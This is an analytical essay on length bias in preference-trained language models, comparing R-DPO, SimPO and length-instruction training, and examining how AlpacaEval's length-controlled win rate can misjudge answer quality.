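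The gains of close to 20% on the dialogues and close to 15% on the summaries come from comparing different runs. Penalized models trained with a small $\beta$ wrote answers of about the same average length as ordinary DPO models trained with $\beta = 0.5$, and won significantly more often. (The paper names the small values as 0.05 and 0.01, but 0.01 was not among the values trained, so the second is probably 0.1.)

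An ordinary DPO model with $\beta = 0.5$ writes shorter answers because training keeps it close to the reference model, which also limits what else it can learn. The penalized models moved further from the reference, as their higher KL divergence shows. The 15–20% gain is therefore over DPO with a larger $\beta$, the other available way of keeping answers short. The gain over DPO at its best setting is near zero in the fixed-$\beta$ comparison. Anyone who wants short answers still has good reason to prefer the penalty, at least for this model and these two datasets.

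### What the plot adds, and what equal averages leave unmatched

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to predict how a model would do if its answers were a different length, so it depends on an estimated length coefficient and an assumed curve. A plot of win rate against length can compare two models with the same average length without relying on that coefficient or curve. GPT-4 judged the actual answers from both models, and if it favors longer answers, both models should receive about the same bonus on average, however large it is. A model that wins more often with shorter answers needs no correction either, since a preference for length would have counted against it.

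Models with equal average length get about the same bonus only if the bonus grows linearly with length. Suppose the dataset's answers all have 80 tokens and two models both average 100. One always writes 100 tokens, while the other writes 20 on half of the prompts and 180 on the rest. Suppose also that the judge rates all the answers' content equally and that its preference for length follows AlpacaEval's tanh curve, with a coefficient of 0.8 and a fixed scale of 50 tokens. The first model then beats the dataset's answers 57.5% of the time and the second 51.1%. This gap of about 6 points comes only from how the lengths are spread. It is too small to account for gains of 15–20%, but it would be enough to create or hide a typical difference between two training methods.

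Equal averages also don't show which prompts get the long answers. Two models can have the same average length even if only one of them writes its longer answers for the questions that need them. Matching lengths answer by answer, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* does, removes the difference in spread but cannot show whether a given length suited the question.

Matching length, by any method, does not check whether an answer is true. Park and colleagues print samples in which the length-penalized model's answer beats the dataset's answer, and one is about renting a U-Haul truck. The ordinary DPO answer rambles about driver's manuals and plastic packaging. The penalized answer is short and clear, but it gives a requirement of "2.5 years of driving experience" that has no support in the conversation and looks invented.

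A smaller test used Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with answers written by language models and ranked by GPT. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers a judge scores from 1 to 10, the penalty changed the average score from 6.48 to 6.50 and the average length from 276 to 269 tokens. The score rose on the first turn and fell on the second. These results alone don't clearly show that the penalty had an effect. Park and colleagues list as limitations the single model size in the main experiments and the two fairly small human-labelled datasets.

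### R-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

Later papers tested R-DPO on larger models as one of several baselines for their own methods. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested published DPO and R-DPO models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder problem-solving prompts. The Arena-Hard score it reports is a win rate with no adjustment for length.

In the Base settings, researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on example dialogues and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the Instruct settings, they started from the developers' finished chat models and used preference pairs labelled by a small reward model. The table shows how win rates (in percent) and average answer lengths on AlpacaEval change from DPO to R-DPO.

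| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 18.1 → 21.2 | 16.0 → 15.6 | 10.4 → 8.0 | 1,732 → 1,451 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 25.4 → 21.9 | 23.9 → 25.0 | 15.9 → 17.2 | 1,732 → 3,000 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 36.1 → 32.2 | 31.9 → 27.6 | 16.3 → 16.1 | 1,719 → 1,692 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 43.8 → 46.2 | 42.3 → 43.9 | 32.6 → 33.1 | 1,923 → 1,904 |

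On Mistral-Base, R-DPO's answers were 16% shorter than DPO's, and the judge preferred them about as often. The length adjustment adds 2.1 points to DPO's raw win rate and 5.6 to R-DPO's, so R-DPO's entire 3.1-point gain comes from the adjustment. This pattern best fits answers that are shorter and about as good. Their content could be somewhat better if the judge's preference for length hid the improvement, but the Arena-Hard results show no sign of that.

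Arena-Hard does not clearly show that they are worse, either. The detailed results in *ConfPO* give R-DPO's score as 8.0 with a 95% interval from 8.4 to 11.1, which does not contain 8.0, so one of these numbers must be wrong. If the interval is right, R-DPO's score is near DPO's 10.4, and most of the apparent drop disappears.

Llama-3-Base shows the opposite pattern. Its adjusted rate fell by 3.5 points while its raw rate and Arena-Hard score rose. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with the length penalty wrote 73% more than the ordinary DPO model, but its raw win rate was only 1.1 points higher, less than one standard deviation (1.5 points). This supports the reading that its AlpacaEval answers were longer but no better, and that the adjusted rate moved in the right direction rather than unfairly penalizing a good model.

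The rise on Arena-Hard needs a separate explanation, because R-DPO's answers there were 6% shorter than DPO's. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (14.1 to 18.1 for DPO, 15.7 to 18.5 for R-DPO), so the rise may be chance. The contrast in length between the benchmarks may come from how the answers were generated. Yoon and colleagues always took the most probable next token on Arena-Hard but sampled with considerable randomness on AlpacaEval, where a minority of answers that failed to stop could have pulled the average up to 3,000. If so, the penalty did not teach the model to write longer answers in general.

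In the two Instruct settings, average lengths differ by less than 2%, so these are equal-length comparisons like those Park and colleagues made, and the raw win rates need no adjustment. R-DPO scored 4.3 points lower than DPO on Mistral-Instruct and 1.6 points higher on Llama-3-Instruct, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 1.7 on each score. Neither result is close to a gain of 15–20%, probably because these DPO models already wrote answers of that length without needing a very large $\beta$ to limit them.

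Results for the same method and model also differ between papers. *AlphaDPO* (2024) reports a raw AlpacaEval rate of 17.9% for DPO on Mistral-Instruct and 22.2% for R-DPO, a gain of 4.3 points where Yoon and colleagues found a loss of 4.3. The length-controlled rate rose by only 1.1 points. On Llama-3-Instruct, R-DPO had a length-controlled rate of 40.3%, compared with 40.2% for DPO, and a raw rate of 37.3%, compared with 38.1%. The two methods' Arena-Hard scores in *AlphaDPO* differed by less than 2 points on either model, with or without style adjustment. A gain or loss of 4 points for R-DPO in a single paper is therefore weak evidence about the method.

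The choice of $\alpha$ may explain some of the disagreement. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained R-DPO on versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and concluded that earlier length fixes either control length too little or reduce performance somewhat. They tried ten values of the length setting for their own rival method, but fixed R-DPO's $\alpha$ at 0.05. Park and colleagues had used that value for summaries of under 40 tokens, where a gap of 14 tokens adds 0.7 to the sum inside $\sigma$. Between chatbot answers, a gap of 200 tokens adds 10. If the preferred answer is the longer one, the pair starts training with a weight below 0.0001 and has almost no effect on the model. Yet the Phi-2 model, trained on UltraFeedback with the same $\alpha$, wrote answers only 2.5% shorter than ordinary DPO's, so these starting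 weights don't reliably predict how much a penalty will shorten answers.

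## SimPO and the gap between raw and length-controlled win rates

R-DPO subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward, while SimPO (simple preference optimization) divides the reward by the number of tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) reported in *SimPO* length-controlled win rates up to 6.4 points above DPO's, and later papers often treat SimPO as the method to beat. They also argued that a model exploits length very little if its length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw win rate. The result of that check depends mostly on the length of the baseline's answers.

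### Average log-probability as the reward

SimPO's reward for an answer is the average log-probability of its tokens, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. It uses no reference model. With $a_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/|y|$ for that average, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[a_\theta(x,y_w) - a_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

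The target margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's. For one of their models, Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 and $\gamma$ to 1.6. The preferred answer then reaches the target when its average log-probability per token is 0.8 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes the geometric mean of its token probabilities about 2.2 times as high. Training gives more weight to pairs below the target than to pairs above it.

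The division matters because a log-probability is never positive, so each extra token can only lower the sum. Suppose a preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The sums are −200 and −120, so a reward based on the sum would rank the rejected answer far ahead. Training could reverse this by raising the preferred answer's average above −0.6, but Meng and colleagues argue that this inflates the probability of long text and can make the model degenerate. With averages, the preferred answer already leads by 0.2, or 0.4 after multiplication by $\beta = 2$, and length by itself no longer changes the reward.

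DPO offsets some of this effect, because the reference model's log-probability also falls with every token. On held-out answers, the correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's correlation is close to that of the model before preference training.

Dividing by length doesn't remove every incentive to write more. The average rises whenever a new token is more predictable than the ones before it, so stock phrases can raise the reward while adding length. The preference labels may still favour long answers, and the margin $\gamma$ may also encourage longer answers. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which changes the shape of SimPO's reward, found that a larger $\gamma$ led to longer answers.

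### Training without the division

Meng and colleagues retrained two models with the division or the margin removed. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates in percent and average answer lengths in characters.

| Model | Training | Raw | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | SimPO | 20.8 | 21.5 | 16.6 | 1,868 |
| | without division | 13.2 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 2,345 |
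| | without margin | 14.3 | 16.8 | 11.7 | – |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | SimPO | 34.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 | 2,193 |
| | without division | 19.7 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 2,067 |
| | without margin | 34.2 | 30.9 | 20.5 | – |

Without the division by length, Mistral-Base wrote answers that were 26% longer, but its raw win rate fell. The judge's preference for length should have helped those answers, so they were almost certainly worse. Meng and colleagues report that they contained long, repetitive passages. Mistral-Instruct's raw win rate fell by 15 points, although its answers on AlpacaEval were slightly shorter.

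*AlphaDPO* repeats this test on four Instruct models and reports a much milder result. Without dividing by length, the raw win rate was 2.4 to 6.1 points higher on all four models, but the length-controlled rate was 1.2 to 6.4 points lower on three and 0.3 points higher on Mistral-Instruct. This is the expected pattern if dividing by length mainly made answers shorter.

The two papers disagree most on Mistral-Instruct, where the raw win rate without division by length is 19.7% in one and 38.2% in the other. The choice of $\beta$ may explain part of this gap. A value suited to average log-probabilities near −1 is far too large for summed log-probabilities in the hundreds. If Meng and colleagues kept SimPO's $\beta$, nearly all the training weight would have gone to pairs whose preferred answer was longer, and the drop in win rate would be partly due to poor tuning.

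Adding the division to DPO is a better test of the length fix because it changes nothing else in the objective. On Mistral-Base, it raised DPO's raw win rate from 12.5% to 17.7%, its length-controlled rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, and its Arena-Hard score from 10.4% to 15.2%, closing most of the gap to SimPO. On Mistral-Instruct, all three scores fell, and the length-controlled rate dropped from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, since preferred answers were markedly longer than rejected ones in the Base data but about as long in the Instruct data. So the division seems to help when the data have a length bias, and it can do harm when they don't.

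### What an adjusted rate above the raw rate means

Meng and colleagues write that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and they take this as a sign that it exploits length very little. SimPO on Mistral-Instruct, one of their four main models, is an exception, with a length-controlled rate of 32.1% and a raw rate of 34.8%. Even without this exception, the inference would be weak because of how the regression behind the score works.

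Let $m_x$ be the sum of the model and instruction terms for prompt $x$, let $t_x$ be the scaled length difference, and let $\phi$ be the length coefficient. The regression's average prediction is close to the raw win rate, so

$$\text{LC} - \text{raw} \;\approx\; 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(m_x) - \sigma(m_x + \phi\, t_x)\big]$$

Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, if $\phi$ is positive, the difference for a prompt is positive exactly when $t_x$ is negative, meaning the model's answer is shorter than the baseline's. The quality of the answer enters through $m_x$, which affects the size of the difference but not its sign. So a model whose answers are all shorter than the baseline's gets an adjusted rate above its raw rate, regardless of their quality.

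For example, with a coefficient of 0.8 and answers with a scaled difference of −0.3, both a weak model and a strong model pass the check. The weak model, with $m_x = -2.5$, has a raw rate of 6.1% and an adjusted rate of 7.6%. The strong model, with $m_x = 0.8$, has a raw rate of 63.6% and an adjusted rate of 69.0%.

The results in *SimPO* follow this pattern closely. The paper evaluates four starting models, each without preference training and after training with each of nine methods, for a total of 40 models. The adjusted win rate is higher than the raw rate for all 31 models whose answers average up to 1,927 characters, and for none of the nine whose answers average 1,977 or more. Those 31 include two models without preference training, whose raw win rates are only 4.6% and 6.2%.

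A model's length-controlled win rate can exceed its raw win rate even after the model has learned to write much longer answers. Mistral-Base averaged 914 characters before preference training. CPO, another method without a reference model, doubled this to 1,827, and SimPO raised it to 1,868. Both still have length-controlled rates above their raw rates because their answers started out so short. If a larger gap meant less exploitation of length, DPO would exploit length less than SimPO on three of the four starting models, including Mistral-Base, where the gap is 2.6 points for DPO and 0.7 for SimPO.

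Average length does not perfectly predict the sign of the gap. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) reports versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B whose adjusted rates exceed their raw rates, with answers averaging up to 2,073 characters. A few very long answers could produce such an average even if most answers are shorter than the baseline's. An adjusted rate above the raw rate therefore suggests that a model's wins aren't due to writing longer answers than the baseline, but it doesn't show whether training taught the model to pad.

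### DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2

Comparing how the two scores change between methods is more informative. The table shows the change from DPO to SimPO in Meng and colleagues' results. In the last row, a stronger reward model labelled the training pairs. The DPO figures differ from those Yoon and colleagues obtained when they tested published models.

| Model | Raw | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length |
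|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 12.5 → 20.8 | 15.1 → 21.5 | 10.4 → 16.6 | 1,477 → 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 24.9 → 34.8 | 26.8 → 32.1 | 16.3 → 21.0 | 1,808 → 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 15.5 → 20.3 | 18.2 → 22.0 | 15.9 → 23.4 | 1,585 → 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 37.9 → 40.5 | 40.3 → 44.7 | 32.6 → 33.8 | 1,883 → 1,825 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, better labels | 47.5 → 47.5 | 48.2 → 53.7 | 35.2 → 36.5 | 2,000 → 1,777 |

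In the first three rows, SimPO's answers are 13% to 26% longer than DPO's, so shorter answers cannot explain its higher adjusted rates. The adjustment reduces SimPO's raw gain here, leaving about half to four-fifths of it. These rows are good evidence that SimPO's answers improved, provided the regression deducts enough for length.

The Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted for length. SimPO's largest gain there, 7.5 points on Llama-3-Base, came with answers that were 25% longer. When CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues suggested that the benchmark might favour longer answers, which may also have inflated SimPO's own gain.

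On Llama-3-Instruct with the original labels, SimPO's raw win rate was 2.6 points higher, and its answers were 3% shorter. This comparison needs no length adjustment, but each raw rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so chance could explain the difference.

With the better labels, the two models have equal raw win rates, and SimPO's entire 5.5-point lead comes from the length adjustment. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, and Meng and colleagues attribute its higher adjusted rate in this case to that difference. Equal raw rates alone can't show whether SimPO's content is better or its answers are only more concise.

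*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar case within a single method. It adds a length-controlling term to a SimPO-like loss. When the term's strength was increased from 0.05 to 1.0 on Mistral-Base, average length fell from 1,751 to 1,351 characters. The raw win rate barely moved, from 14.6% to 14.9%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 16.1% to 20.9%. Almost all of that 4.8-point gain comes from the win rate's length adjustment. The paper also reports a new run of SimPO on Mistral-Base that reached a length-controlled rate of 17.7%, compared with 21.5% in the original. Repeating the training can evidently change the score by nearly as much as many papers claim for a new method.

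### When the raw rate falls and the adjusted rate rises

In Sun's results for Llama-3-Instruct 8B, SimPO has a lower raw win rate than DPO (37.65% versus 39.49%) but a higher length-controlled win rate (44.01% versus 41.84%). SimPO's responses are also shorter, averaging 1,763 characters versus 1,909 for DPO.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Assume again that all of a model's answers have the same scaled length difference and that there is no instruction term. DPO's two scores then imply a length term of −0.10, and SimPO's imply −0.26. If SimPO had changed only the length, its raw rate would have been

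$$\sigma(-0.33 - 0.26) = 35.6\%$$

The judge gave SimPO a raw win rate of 37.65%, 1.8 points below DPO's. By the regression's estimate, shortening the answers should have lowered the win rate by 3.9 points, so the regression attributes the difference of about two points to better content. If shortening the answers lowered it by only 1.8 points, then SimPO's content is no better than DPO's. Both differences are also small enough to be chance if the scores vary as much as those in the table above.

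Sun names the length-controlled rate as the primary metric because automatic judges are known to favour longer answers. The paper's new method, DPOP, adds a penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty makes the model less likely to repeat the answer the reference model would give, but only on pairs where the model still assigns a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one.

On Llama-3-Instruct, DPOP's leads are smaller in length-controlled win rate than in raw win rate. Its lead over DPO falls from 8.1 points to 4.5, and its lead over SimPO falls from 9.9 points to 2.3. DPOP's answers average 2,057 characters. But Sun also used the length-controlled rate to pick the best settings from a search, on the same prompts used for the final result, which tends to inflate the chosen settings' score. The fifth-best setting scored 43.5%, slightly below SimPO.

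### Four comparisons on Gemma

Several papers compare DPO and SimPO on Gemma 2 9B, but Sun's raw and length-controlled win rates for DPO are almost certainly swapped. Sun lists 70.40% raw and 66.90% length-controlled. *AlphaDPO* gives the same two numbers the other way round, and a second table in *AlphaDPO* has nearly the same values in that order. Every other Gemma model in Sun's paper has a higher length-controlled rate than raw rate, including models with longer answers than DPO's, and Gupta and colleagues also found a higher length-controlled rate for DPO. Correcting the swap reduces SimPO's lead in length-controlled win rate from 6.2 points to 2.7.

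The table shows the change from DPO to SimPO in each paper, with Sun's figures corrected.

| Source | Raw | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | – | 67.8 → 72.4 | 58.9 → 59.1 |
| *AlphaDPO* | 66.9 → 65.0 | 70.4 → 72.4 | 58.8 → 57.8 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 65.8 → 67.4 | 67.8 → 73.7 | 60.7 → about 59 |
| Sun | 66.9 → 66.1 | 70.4 → 73.1 | – |

SimPO leads DPO by 2 to 6 points on the length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons. Without the length adjustment, most of that lead disappears. SimPO's raw win rate is 1.6 points higher than DPO's in one paper and 0.8 and 1.9 points lower in two others, and on Arena-Hard it is either level with DPO or slightly behind. Sun's SimPO answers were 8% shorter than DPO's. The simplest reading is that on Gemma the judge rates the two methods' answers about equally, and SimPO's lead comes mainly from the adjustment's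 credit for shorter answers. The judge's bias toward longer answers could still be hiding a modest improvement.

### SimPO's rank in Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that SimPO produced a better model comes from blind votes by people on Chatbot Arena. Meng and colleagues used only automatic scores while developing their Gemma model, then submitted it to the Arena. The original Gemma 2 9B ranked 36th and the SimPO version ranked 25th, first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as of 16 September 2024. A model that had only learned to get high scores from GPT-4 Turbo would be unlikely to climb eleven places.

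On AlpacaEval, the same model's raw win rate rose from 38.1% to 65.9%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. Its answers were 17% longer than the original model's, so voters' preference for longer answers may have contributed to its rise in the Arena.

The votes compare SimPO with the model it started from. Meng and colleagues report no Arena rank for a Gemma model trained with DPO on the same data, so the result supports the whole training recipe, including the reward model that labelled the pairs. It doesn't show whether SimPO did better than DPO would have, or how much dividing by length contributed.

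### Tasks with known answers

Tests with a fixed answer key don't need a judge. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. "Before" means before preference training.

| Model | GSM8K: before | DPO | SimPO | TruthfulQA: before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 50.7 |
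| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 45.3 | 53.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, better labels | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 63.9 |

SimPO beats DPO on TruthfulQA in four of the five rows. On GSM8K, it is about level with DPO in three rows and 5 to 7 points worse in the other two. Both methods score below the starting model on GSM8K in all five rows. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two methods are within 1.3 points of each other in every row.

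None of these results isolates the effect of SimPO's length normalization, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a margin. TruthfulQA and MMLU are usually scored from the probabilities a model assigns to given options, so the model writes no answer and its verbosity can't affect the score. GSM8K requires a written solution, but only the final number counts. These tests can detect lost knowledge or reasoning, but they don't measure whether a shorter chat answer serves the reader better.

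They can also show that a higher length-controlled win rate doesn't necessarily mean a better model overall. After users complained about the released Llama model, Meng and colleagues retrained it with smaller learning rates, which change the weights less at each step. The scores below are percentages. For the two answer-key tasks, they come from a different test setup, in which the model sees no worked examples.

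| Training of Llama-3-Instruct 8B | Length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.1 points but lowered the mathematics score by 19.6 points and the knowledge score by 7.4. Someone choosing a model by its length-controlled win rate alone would pick the one whose mathematics and knowledge scores had fallen the most. The division by length was the same in every run, so it didn't cause these differences.

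Gemma showed no such loss. Its GSM8K score was 87.4% before training, 88.5% after DPO and 88.0% after SimPO. Its MMLU score was 72.2% after either method, half a point lower than before training. SimPO achieved a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on Gemma without scoring higher in mathematics or general knowledge.

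## Length instructions and very long answers as tests of the adjustment

Researchers can directly test how well the length-controlled win rate removes the effect of length by taking one trained model and changing only the answer length they ask for. If the answers stay equally good, the adjusted rate should stay the same. Comparing DPO with SimPO can't show this, because both the training method and the answer length change. The adjustment is also harder to make reliably when a model's answers are so long that few of them are close to the baseline's length.

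### A model trained to obey length limits

The first test needs a model that can write to a requested length, and many chatbots do this badly. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* began each AlpacaEval prompt with an instruction to answer within a word limit. The limit was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large gave to that prompt. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts, and Claude 3 Opus exceeded it on 37.0%.

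To make the model follow length instructions better, the researchers added length limits to ordinary preference pairs, a method called LIFT (length-instruction fine-tuning). They started with 3,200 pairs and set aside those whose answers differed by fewer than 10 words. Each remaining pair yields two new ones. One has a limit that both answers meet, so the label stays the same. The other has a limit between the two lengths, so the shorter answer becomes the preferred one even if raters had chosen the longer. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 64% of these pairs. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on the old and new pairs together.

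A Llama 2 70B base model exceeded the length limit on 65.8% of prompts after ordinary DPO and on 7.1% after LIFT-DPO. With limits a tenth as long, the DPO model exceeded them almost every time, while the LIFT-DPO model did so on fewer than 10% of prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded the original limits on 7.1% of prompts after DPO and on 3.1% after LIFT-DPO.

### One model's scores from 23% to 29%

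The researchers then scaled all the limits by a common factor and computed the length-controlled win rate of the LIFT-DPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for different values of that factor. The win rate ranged from 23%, level with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct (22.9%), to 29%, level with Mistral Medium, a commercial model. With no length instruction, the LIFT-DPO model averaged 285 words and scored 26.5%, only 0.2 points above the ordinary DPO version. The requested length therefore affected the win rate far more than the choice between the two training methods.

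*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* concludes that the adjusted rate can still be manipulated, and in practice a developer could try several lengths and report the best one. But the result doesn't show that the adjustment failed, because the answers changed in more than length, as they did with the concise and detailed prompts. When asked for help with handwriting in at most 20 words, the trained model writes only that it would be happy to help. With a limit of 40 words, its answer mentions practice, posture and grip, and with 80 it begins a list of tips. The published version of the paper also notes that people may really prefer more detailed answers, and that writing more tokens gives a model more computation.

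If content were equally good at every length and the adjustment worked, the curve of adjusted win rate against target length would be flat. Instead, it peaks at one length, which is hard to interpret. Where the rate rises with length, the regression may remove too little of the judge's preference for length, or the shorter answers may leave out something useful. Where it falls, the regression may remove too much, or the extra text may be padding the judge dislikes.

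Moving from 23% to 29% takes a change of 0.31 in the sum inside $\sigma$. If the two target lengths gave scaled length differences of −0.9 and −0.4, the estimated length coefficient would have to be roughly 0.6 too low at both to explain the whole range. An error that size is most of the 0.8 assumed in the earlier worked example, so unless the estimates were far off, some of the movement probably came from the answers themselves.

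The estimates could be far off, though. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, is one of the three models that set the limit, so the limit is never longer than the baseline's answer, and on 91.1% of prompts it is shorter. At any factor up to 1, a model that obeys the limit will almost never write more than the baseline, so the regression has to predict the win rate at equal length from answers that are nearly all shorter than the baseline's.

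Chance also widens the range. Near a win rate of 26%, the standard error on 805 prompts can be about 1.5 points. If ten settings had independent errors of that size, the highest and lowest would differ by about 4.6 points on average, even if there were no real difference between the settings. But the settings use the same prompts, which makes their errors similar, so chance probably accounts for much less than that.

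### What shortening does to judged quality

Measuring the quality of the shortened answers separately would help to distinguish leftover bias from lost content. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Say Less, Mean Better* for MinimalLM, a system that shortens answers without any training. MinimalLM first instructs the model to give a complete answer within about 200 words. As an answer grows past a set length, the system raises the probability of the token that ends it, but only where a sentence, list or code block is complete.

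The researchers tested three open models on 330 questions from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 without being told which system had produced it. The last two rows of the table show original answers that they cut to save as many tokens as MinimalLM does.

| Answers | Tokens saved | Judged incomplete | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 14.7% | 8.42 |
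| Instruction only | 45.3% | 22.0% | 8.07 |
| Raised stop probability only | 32.6% | 55.2% | 7.51 |
| MinimalLM | 47.6% | 23.4% | 8.04 |
| Original, truncated | about 48% | 89% | 6.46 |
| Original, truncated and trimmed to a full sentence | about 48% | 60% | 6.82 |

Removing almost half the tokens lowered the score by 0.38 points. The drop may partly reflect the judge's preference for length and partly a loss of content. The judge marked 22.9% of MinimalLM's answers as missing requested information, compared with 12.6% of the originals. But these judgments agreed only weakly with a manual reading (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the judge reported missing information too often. The researchers checked 24 MinimalLM answers by hand and found none incomplete.

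Truncated answers of about the same length scored 1.6 points lower than MinimalLM's, so how an answer is shortened matters much more here than how many tokens are removed. AlpacaEval's regression doesn't account for this difference and, with the same coefficient, would add back as much for a truncated answer as for a well-planned short one. Alyosify and colleagues don't report a length-controlled win rate, so we don't know how far the regression would misjudge the two in practice.

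The results suggest that a limit of around 200 words does little harm. A 20-word limit is much stricter, so real losses of content probably matter most at the shortest limits on the LIFT-DPO curve.

### Scoring answers against a length limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes to avoid the regression by making length part of the task. Its version of AlpacaEval uses answers from three models to set the stated length limit, and any answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. The judge compares the other answers with the shortest of those three, which meets the limit.

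This removes the reward for unlimited padding, but it combines answer quality and compliance with the length limit in one number. The last column below separates them by dividing each model's win rate by its share of answers within the limit.

| Model | Training | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| | R-DPO | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% |
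| | LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12.2% |
| | LIFT-DPO | 2.7% | 14.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% |
| | LIFT-DPO | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27.0% |
| | LIFT-DPO | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% |

On Llama 2 70B Base, LIFT-DPO nearly triples the win rate of ordinary DPO, but among answers within the limit the two are about one point apart. On Llama 3 8B Base, the whole gain disappears in the same comparison. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts on which the DPO models stayed within the limit may be easier. Still, most of LIFT-DPO's gain on the two base models seems to come from obeying the limit, which is useful to someone who asked for a short answer but doesn't mean the content improved.

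The ordinary AlpacaEval scores, without length instructions, are also mixed. LIFT-DPO raised the length-controlled rate on three of the four models, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. On Llama 2 70B Chat, that rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5%, while the raw rate rose from 12.6% to 12.9% and answers became 11% longer. The discussion of this model cites only the raw rate, but for the two Llama 3 models, whose raw rates fell, it cites the rise in the length-controlled rate. Switching between the two scores this way makes it possible to report an improvement for every model.

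### A model whose answers grew by 1,883 characters

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* includes a result that may show the adjustment failing. The researchers compared preference datasets and training objectives by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each combination. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred answer and Llama wrote every rejected one. The possible failure appeared after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which taught the model to imitate GPT-4 Turbo.

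This model's answers were 1,883 characters longer on average than the original Llama's, and its length-controlled win rate was 6.99 points higher. The researchers compared this gain with the model's gains on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions from established benchmarks, where GPT-3.5 Turbo checks whether a response agrees with the known correct answer. The model's best gains were 2.45 points on one version of the test and 5.05 on another. The researchers considered the adjusted win rate disproportionately high and suspected that the regression estimate was bad because positivity did not hold.

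The condition comes from causal inference, where every kind of subject must have some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. A study can't estimate a drug's effect on patients over 80 if none of them took it. Similarly, AlpacaEval can't reliably estimate how the judge would rate this model's answers at the baseline's length if almost none are close to that length.

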